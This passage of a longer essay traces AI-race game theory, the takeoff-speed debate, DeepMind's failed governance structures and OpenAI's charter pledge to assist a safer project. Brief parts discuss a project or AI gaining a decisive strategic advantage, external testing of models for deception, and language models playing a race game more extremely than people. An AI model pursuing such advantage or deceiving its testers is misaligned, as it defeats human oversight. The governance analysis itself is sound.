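With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. The second team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

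Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 1 equals the capability a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions take a year, a leader facing maximum enmity needs a one-year lead, the same minimum that Yudkowsky reached by different reasoning. At an enmity of 0.4, a lead of a little under five months is enough. With a lead of only about five weeks, the leader would be fully safe only if enmity were 0.1 or lower.

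Bostrom's interest in collaboration therefore matters for a plan built around one project. A careful leader can make up for a short lead if its rivals believe they would benefit from its success. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams.

The opposite attitude increases the lead that caution requires. "The Free World Must Prevail," an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depends on the race. A government that believes this has an enmity close to 1. If its rival feels the same, whichever is ahead needs the largest possible lead to be safe.

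### More teams and more information

The general model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity when µ = 2, which means the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
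|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

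"Racing to the Precipice" calls it more surprising that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can cut its safety slightly to improve its chance of winning, but this also makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams and µ = 2, that added danger is just large enough to keep both fully safe. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival can see that it must cut its safety to win.

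This gives a careful project another reason for secrecy besides protecting its lead. But as Armstrong and colleagues noted, secrecy also makes trust harder to build, so it could increase enmity. When enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public is safer than having each team know only its own.

The authors noted that real teams, unlike those in the model, have uncertain information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others and don't know exactly how safe their systems are. Real teams also adjust gradually instead of going straight to the equilibrium. A more important simplification may be that every team in the model knows the true risk. Shulman and Armstrong had earlier feared that the most optimistic developers would take the lead, and a rival that wrongly thinks its AI is safe won't hold back just because enmity is low.

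### Race models since 2025

Newer models differ on whether the threat of a shared catastrophe slows anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't, because the catastrophe would hurt every player equally, so its size cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. That makes sense if a rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous, since waiting then leaves the risk unchanged, but less sense if a player can reduce the risk by taking more care, as the winner can in the 2013 model.

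*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for both racing and restraint. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable AI gets ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. A permanent race is possible when this risk is low, but not when it is high. Faster safety research also favours restraint, but in one version of the model the firms may race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

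According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose only once, while firms in the newer one can hold back on the condition that the other does too, which requires them to see what the other is doing. The newer result seems more relevant to companies that expect to compete for years. The paper also describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that supports the older warning about the number of competitors. In that model, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

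Other recent work questions whether racing is in a racer's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook how it encourages opponents to race. Critch made a similar argument about laboratories that plan pivotal acts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or observe a moratorium, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to choose the moratorium. In the model, racing improves a country's chance of winning, but less so when luck plays a large part, and the country has to weigh that gain against the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

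*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies how players behave in a simplified race in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but each unsafe choice increases the chance that the winner loses everything at the end. If each company must stick to one approach throughout, both will be unsafe when the maximum risk of that loss is below about 52 percent, and both will be safe when it is above 92 percent. In between, either outcome is stable, and a company does best to be safe if it expects the other to be.

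In the experiment, falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices. Bostrom had likewise warned against letting a project know that it was losing. But the setback in this game affects only the winner, so the experiment can't show how people would act if their choices also endangered everyone else. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had AI language models play the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. Simulated races between models may therefore be a poor guide to what human executives would do.

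### What if takeoff is slow?

A careful project can use a lead to work on safety only if it has one, but Paul Christiano doubted that a single project would get far enough ahead to dominate. In a guest note for Grace's reading group, he argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hiding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

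One reader thought this was too demanding, because a project would only have to overpower the world's armies, or could steal what it needed. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that version will already have most of the effect. He therefore expected that by the time anyone had a superintelligence, rivals would have strong systems too and the world would already have changed enormously. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports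 that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano point by point in a 2021 exchange, arguing that a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology may have almost none of the impact. He said that no earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's value, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful. This is a good reason to expect useful systems along the way, but it doesn't rule out a late jump in what they can do.

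Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument but reached a different conclusion. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster speeds he supposed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, and he thought a project could get that far ahead. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

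The leader wouldn't have to produce more discoveries than everyone else combined. Suppose the leader has ten secret discoveries, ten followers have eight each, and everyone can use whatever is public. The followers have 80 secrets in total, but each can use only its own eight, so the leader is ahead of each of them. Kokotajlo thought that spying and leaks would not speed up 10 to 100 times just because research did, and that investors could support a company for years without making it sell its best work.

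The followers could pool their secrets. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as one project. His conclusion may therefore still hold, but a broad coalition is very different from the small, secretive project that early planners had in mind.

Measuring the lead in years is also a problem, because the lead shrinks if the followers speed up. A tenfold speedup cuts a one-year lead to about five weeks unless the leader finds some other way to pull ahead. Kokotajlo later decided that his core argument had failed. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, though he still thought a slow takeoff could produce one.

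Economic growth has not settled the dispute. World output would have to grow by about 19 percent a year to double in four years, and actual growth is far lower. By Christiano's measure, a slow takeoff hasn't started. But Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth to continue until the world ended abruptly, so the same figures fit his view as well.

The competition between companies looks more like what Christiano expected, and the leaders appear to be only weeks apart in some research. That makes a long lead before takeoff unlikely, but a short one could still become decisive. On Bostrom's illustrative curve, a project one month ahead ends up 40 times as capable as its rival.

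## DeepMind's hope for one scientific team under independent oversight

DeepMind's founders tried to create the kind of project that MIRI and Bostrom mostly wrote about. In 2010, when few people were interested in AI, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company to build AGI. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. They hoped one scientific team would stay in the lead while independent people oversaw it.

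### A secluded team for the last steps

People around DeepMind used "singleton" to mean a single AGI project, a narrower sense than Bostrom's, which is a world with one decision-making body. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, Mallaby (2026) writes that Hassabis thought a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. His models were the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about gifted children training to fight aliens. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on critics and rivals such as Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever.

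Hassabis wanted the scientists to gather late in the process. In a March 2022 interview on DeepMind's podcast, he said he expected gradual progress until AI entered a "grey zone" shortly before AGI, where systems would begin to seem strange. An AI might have a truly original idea, produce a scientific theory that held up, or find a problem of its own that it wanted to solve. Developers might then stop improving performance and study their systems in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what the systems could and couldn't do. Hassabis wanted the world's best mathematicians to help, and had already raised the idea with one of them, Terence Tao.

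A listener asked whether Hassabis meant that DeepMind would pause alone or that everyone would. DeepMind's lead would have to last longer than the pause if it paused alone. It wouldn't need a lead if everyone paused, but its rivals would have to agree. The listener also asked why the mathematicians should wait for systems to seem strange when Hassabis thought AGI might be only a decade away.

Some of his signs have arguably appeared since. By August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. But people still chose the research goals, so it was less clear whether AI had shown another of his signs, finding its own problems.

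Hassabis later compared the last stage to a more public project, CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many European governments fund together. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on a later interview, records that he still considered a "CERN for AI" the best path for the final few years before AGI. Others have since proposed public versions. The comparison is imperfect because CERN publishes its results, while Hassabis expected openness about AI to become dangerous within two to four years.

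He also didn't want one AI to run the world afterwards. Once international cooperation had produced safe designs, different people and countries could have AGIs of their own. His single project was meant for getting through a dangerous period, as was MIRI's limited first AGI. But he seems to have differed from MIRI in expecting that safe designs would make it acceptable for many others to have AGI.

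### The terms of the sale

DeepMind started with about $2.25 million from Peter Thiel and his venture capital firm. By late 2012, Thiel no longer wanted to invest more, partly because the company had become too expensive. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students auctioned their services to technology companies. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early, and Google hired the three for $44 million, almost twenty times the first big investment in DeepMind.

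Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he decided he had to sell once the largest technology companies were competing for researchers. DeepMind's hope of leading alone was therefore in trouble before OpenAI existed, because a small company could not pay for the people and computers it needed to stay ahead, even though it might have the best ideas.

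The founders set two conditions for a sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company for $650 million in January 2014.

Mallaby gives a slightly different explanation, in which Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Mallaby also emphasises Google's ability to supply computing power. All these reasons may have counted, but if computing power mattered most, the founders had less room to insist on strong oversight.

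Elon Musk, who had also tried to buy DeepMind, lost his place in it when Google took over. *The control key* (2023) reports that he had invested $5 million to monitor what the company was doing. He invested after Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines might be as great a threat to humanity as a world war or an asteroid.

Some observers doubted that the promised board would have much influence. One asked online whether DeepMind could take back its intellectual property if Google ignored the board. Another replied that nobody should rely on a contract to hold up against Google's lawyers, though a board might at least get Google's founders, Larry Page or Sergey Brin, personally involved.

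### One meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on August 14, 2015, almost nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page and Musk both attended. About a month earlier, at Musk's birthday party, they had argued about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. He called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and their friendship ended.

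This was a serious problem for a safety board. Overseers can disagree about how likely an accident is and still agree on precautions. Agreeing is much harder if one of them thinks machines replacing people might be a good result.

The board never met again. Musk and several others founded OpenAI at the end of the year, partly because they feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", as a later email between the founders put it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had also been at the SpaceX meeting, backed OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

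The order of events makes that accusation hard to confirm. Metz and colleagues say that a few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, which led to OpenAI. The board met at about the same time, so Musk may already have been considering a rival laboratory by then. He could still have learned something useful at the meeting or left it more determined.

DeepMind had shown its plans to people who could afford to compete with it. A project needs overseers who understand the technology and have enough influence to be heard, but those people are also unusually able to start a competitor. Musk's attempt to buy the company the year before was a clear warning of this risk, and DeepMind could have excluded anyone with a large stake in AI.

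The public knew almost none of this. In January 2016, five months after the meeting, Hassabis said that the board was progressing very well. A year later, a Guardian article reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018) reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. Secrecy may protect a project's research, but there was little reason to hide whether its overseers were meeting, and hiding it kept outsiders from asking why they weren't.

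### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders next tried to change the company's relationship with its parent, Alphabet, in an effort known as Project Mario, which Mallaby describes in detail. Under the plan, a new board would have nine seats, three each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either would need the votes of two outsiders to win. This would give the outsiders real power but make it crucial to choose the right ones, as the meeting at SpaceX had shown.

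The founders wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", a name that suggests a duty to the world as well as to shareholders. They planned to raise $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion, even though he had backed OpenAI. Outside money would have made the founders' demands of Alphabet more credible by giving them a way to pay for researchers and computers if the talks failed.

By 2018, a term sheet outlined the main points of a deal, including $15 billion in funding over ten years. That was about 23 times what Google had paid for DeepMind. Term sheets are usually not binding, and this one never became a final agreement.

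Earlier reporting supports the main parts of Mallaby's story. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet had called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spinout, or a legal structure of the kind non-profits use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. These reports came out five years before Mallaby's book, so the outline doesn't depend on Hassabis's later recollections. Mallaby adds the sums of money and the division of seats.

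Project Mario failed because DeepMind's founders had no way to make Alphabet, which already owned the company, give up authority over some of its most valuable research. Their relationship with Google's leaders had also changed. Page had wanted DeepMind badly in 2014, but he and Brin later became less active at Google. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who was more interested in the near term.

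In 2022, one sceptic compared DeepMind to WhatsApp, the messaging service that Facebook bought in 2014. The sceptic said WhatsApp's founders had contracts promising that it would never carry advertising, and would lose a lot of money if they left early. The founders left, and the advertising came anyway. The sceptic expected Google to ignore any safety committee once AGI was worth a lot of money.

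Competition soon brought DeepMind closer to Google's main business. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about five months earlier, and Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the merger was meant to "significantly accelerate" progress.

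### Does safety depend on governance structures?

After these failures, Hassabis came to believe that safety isn't about governance structures. He had good reasons to be disappointed with them. In 2019, Google set up a separate outside board for its AI work. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that it was due to have eight members and meet four times that year. Google cancelled it after little more than a week because of a controversy over some of the members.

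OpenAI provides stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because its board had the formal power to remove the chief executive. In November 2023, board members tried to force Altman out because they no longer trusted him to build AI for the benefit of humanity. Investors put pressure on the board, employees threatened to leave with Altman, and within five days the board gave in. Yudkowsky had said that the right people need practical as well as legal control, and OpenAI's board had only legal control.

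But these cases don't show that oversight structures are useless. DeepMind's first board met once and included a future competitor. The outside board at Google never started work, and Alphabet ended the talks before anyone could try Project Mario's nine-member board. Facebook refused to accept conditions on the sale, which suggests that at least one prospective buyer expected them to matter.

The founders had little research to guide them when they made these arrangements. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* later found only limited work on the practical design of such boards, and no discussion of how design choices could reduce risks from AI. DeepMind's experience suggests, at least, that the company should not be able to dismiss or ignore its overseers, and that the overseers should not be free to compete with it. Even then, a good board might make a bad decision, or the staff might refuse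 to follow the board when it is right.

The alternative is to rely on the character and influence of whoever runs the laboratory. Hassabis may have been a better safeguard than a weak committee, since he understood the technology and worked on it every day. But this protection lasts only while that person stays in charge and can resist the owners.

### A standards body and a change of management

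Hassabis returned to governance in July 2026 with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that developers were in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. He called on the United States to create a standards body for the most capable models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision.

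The body would first choose benchmarks to identify frontier models. Developers would voluntarily give it access to these models for up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them before deploying a model in the American market. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

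Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the watchdog's board, compared with a third under Project Mario. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and said the laboratory heads agreed with the general direction. Semafor connected the idea to "Plan A", a proposal by some influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay.

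This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety isn't about governance structures, unless Hassabis meant only structures inside a company. An outside body does avoid the main weakness of Project Mario, which was that Alphabet could call it off. The US government had shown in June that it could stop a release when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted a more systematic process.

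The proposal also drops the hope that one laboratory will lead. In the 2022 version, scientists would come together for a pause just before AGI. In the 2026 version, rival companies keep their own projects and slow down together if necessary. This plan is more realistic because they don't need to share their research or trust one winner. But testing models before release would not cover a system that a company uses only internally, and several early planners expected the decisive steps to happen inside a laboratory. The essay also doesn't explain who would order a slowdown or how the body would enforce one abroad. A foreign developer that didn't need American customers would have little reason to submit its models for testing.

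The laboratories took up part of the idea. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body similar to FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned an authority of their own. If the companies also choose the authority's leaders and control its budget, it could have the same problem as a DeepMind ethics board full of Google executives. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued that the success of such a regulator would depend on its design.

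On August 5, Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a memo in which he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai.

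The new arrangement might help Hassabis campaign for a slowdown, since he no longer has to run a company in the race, but it also gives him less direct control over the laboratory. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu said the mission to build AI responsibly would not change, but he also asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late. If safety depends mainly on who is in charge, this change probably matters more than anything in the essay.

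### Was the race inevitable?

Mallaby leans toward the view that a race was inevitable. Hassabis hoped to put the best developers on one team, but they were ambitious and did not want to work under him or trust him with AGI. Rivalry between the United States and China then made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies.

One reviewer of the book was unconvinced, especially by the argument about China. The reviewer pointed out that countries more hostile than the United States and China are now have managed to cooperate on nuclear non-proliferation. The reviewer also read Mallaby's history as suggesting that Musk and Altman had started the race for reasons unrelated to China, and suspected that people mention China to justify a competition they want anyway.

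The nuclear comparison shows that hostile states can cooperate, but AI is harder to inspect than a nuclear weapons programme, as Shulman and Armstrong had argued. The argument about timing is stronger, because fear of China can't explain much about the 2015 quarrel between Musk and Page. That fear may, however, help explain why companies find it hard to stop now.

Some kind of competition was very likely even without that quarrel. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid for Hinton's team in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded. Around 2019, DeepMind also underestimated how much AI would improve with more data and computing power, and Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Even if Musk had never become a rival, another company could have overtaken DeepMind by scaling up its data and computing power first.

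The speed of the race seems less inevitable. Before ChatGPT, the main companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby writes that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product, and that the incentives for a gradual approach collapsed once the public embraced the chatbot. Without the rumour, OpenAI or somebody else would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, but even a year's delay would have been as long as Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need to align its first AGI.

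## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they feared that one company, Google, would control AGI. In April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise could mean helping to create a single leader, which OpenAI was meant to prevent.

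### Someone other than Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He proposed that five people decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. The emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

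So Altman wanted to develop AGI first and then share the results. The public announcement in December put more weight on sharing. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces its text, which said that AI should be as widely and evenly distributed as safety allowed. But the announcement also said the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, which the founders hoped OpenAI would become.

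Musk's main worry was DeepMind. In February 2016, six months after he hosted its ethics board at SpaceX, he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The founders had two ideas about how to prevent that. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, argued that many AI agents of about the same ability could keep any bad one in check. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, thought OpenAI should become less open as AGI got closer, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk agreed. The two ideas didn't fit together well, because if only a few organisations know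 how to build AGI, there may never be many equal agents to restrain one another.

The need for money gave OpenAI another reason to try to lead. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. In July, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had to produce the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

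### The "AGI dictatorship" email

The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares, and control the board at first. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. They told Musk the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiations had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it foolish to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

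They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive. They admitted that the prospect of getting rich within two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

Exhibits from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman support both a flattering and an unflattering account of the founders. According to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, said the others would not compromise on one point, that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. But in an August 2017 document, the writer, apparently Brockman, wondered what would get him to $1 billion. An undated exhibit, which PC Gamer attributes to Altman and guesses is from about 2018, includes the line "Being the Kings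 of AI is not so bad."

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* objects that Musk picked snippets of Brockman's journal that read very differently in context. The trial didn't settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Sutskever and Brockman's fear of a dictatorship was evidently sincere, since they risked losing their biggest donor over it. But some of the same people also badly wanted to win, and they would have to decide whether to step aside.

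In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". He said that to keep it, OpenAI should put more effort into safety and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He added that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. Musk left the following month, and about two months later OpenAI publicly promised to act on Brockman's view.

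### What the clause requires

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI expresses concern that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it.

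The charter doesn't define "value-aligned", but its other promises suggest a meaning. OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". If a value-aligned project has to do the same, much of the contradiction disappears, because OpenAI would help a leader only if the leader didn't intend to keep the power for itself. However, OpenAI would also have a reason to refuse to help a rival it distrusts. DeepMind was the most obvious rival to assist in 2018, but seven months before the charter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that DeepMind's head might become a dictator.

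"Safety-conscious" seems easier to satisfy. A project can worry about safety and still be bad at it, so some projects that Yudkowsky would have considered hopelessly inadequate might qualify. The clause also doesn't require the other project to be safer than OpenAI. Read literally, it could oblige OpenAI to help a project that is careful enough, even if OpenAI believes that project is less careful than itself.

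The charter suggests that a project typically "comes close" when it has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A project with a 30 percent chance of success each year would just qualify, since its chance of failing in both years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. OpenAI might therefore give up its own work for a project that still had no AGI two years later. But if OpenAI waited until success was nearly certain, it would have little time left to help.

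The words "before we do" are ambiguous. They could mean that OpenAI should yield to whichever project is more likely to finish first, or that the rival has to come close to building AGI before OpenAI comes close. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55 percent chance, but OpenAI passed 50 percent a month before the rival did. The clause applies under the first reading but may not apply under the second.

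Nobody outside OpenAI has a role in deciding when the promise applies. The charter doesn't name a judge or explain how to estimate the odds, and it says only that the two-year trigger "might" be typical. Soon after OpenAI published the charter, its communications director told Congress that the document "governs" how the organisation approaches its mission (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). In practice, OpenAI would be judging its own obligation when it had the most to lose by keeping the promise.

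The charter leaves the form of assistance to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could lend the leading project computers and researchers, give it safety research, or merge with it. A merger would combine the most resources, but by Yudkowsky's rule the merged project would be only as secure as the weaker partner.

The promise might also be illegal. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate the pace of AI development, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. If talk of a slowdown is enough to prompt a lawsuit, one company's agreement to stop competing with another probably would be too.

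### When each lab thinks it is the safer one

Suppose lab A thinks an unhurried AGI project would have a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster if A ran it and a 30 percent chance if lab B did, while lab B believes the reverse. If each lab will assist only a project it considers safer than its own, neither will stop competing.

But suppose both labs also believe that racing would raise the risk to 40 percent, whoever won. By its own estimates, each lab would do better to let the other finish than to keep racing, though it would most prefer that the other stop. The charter's wording could break this deadlock because the lab that comes close to building AGI first continues, and the other assists it as long as the leading lab meets a minimum standard, regardless of which lab is safer.

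The promise works only if both labs have made it and agree on how to measure a project's safety and its closeness to AGI. A lab that wants to keep competing can always conclude that its rival isn't safe enough or close enough, and may sincerely believe it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are close to this hard case. Amodei wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". In March 2026, The Information reported that he had told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's deal to supply AI to the US Department of Defense was "safety theater". In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between the two companies for a race toward ever more powerful models.

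OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to test each other's systems, which might have given them better grounds for trust or distrust. They got as far as contracts, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported in September that the deal had collapsed. If they can't agree to inspect each other's models, they are unlikely to agree on which of them should stop.

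### Does a one-sided promise change incentives?

A credible promise to stop competing could make the leading team safer. In the 2013 race model, the leader would no longer have to cut its precautions to stay ahead of a rival that had made such a promise.

Other competitors would still matter if OpenAI stopped competing. Suppose a careful project is one month ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of a third lab. If OpenAI stops, the project's lead grows from one month to six, which might allow a lot of safety work. If the third lab is only five weeks behind, the lead grows by about a week. The clause is most useful when OpenAI and the careful project are far ahead of everyone else. It does not restrain careless projects, which OpenAI never promised to assist and which have made no similar promise.

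Rivals also had little reason to rely on the promise, because they couldn't check whether OpenAI had really stopped. OpenAI, in turn, couldn't tell how close a secretive rival was to AGI. The charter required nothing of other projects in return, so they could keep racing if OpenAI came close first. The promise was easy to make while the time to keep it seemed far away, like Bostrom's proposed pledge to share profits above a trillion dollars a year.

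OpenAI's promise could have made a race worse. A project that persuaded OpenAI it was close to AGI would gain OpenAI's help and no longer have to compete with it, so it would have a reason to hurry or to exaggerate its progress. But it would also have a reason to look careful, and perhaps to be careful.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they couldn't safely slow on their own. They wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. That casts doubt on the idea that one company's promise would be enough.

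The promise had a clearer effect on OpenAI's staff. It gave safety-minded researchers a reason to work there if they believed OpenAI would stop competing when necessary. Amodei, then one of its leading safety researchers, took the promise very seriously.

### Microsoft's power to block a merger

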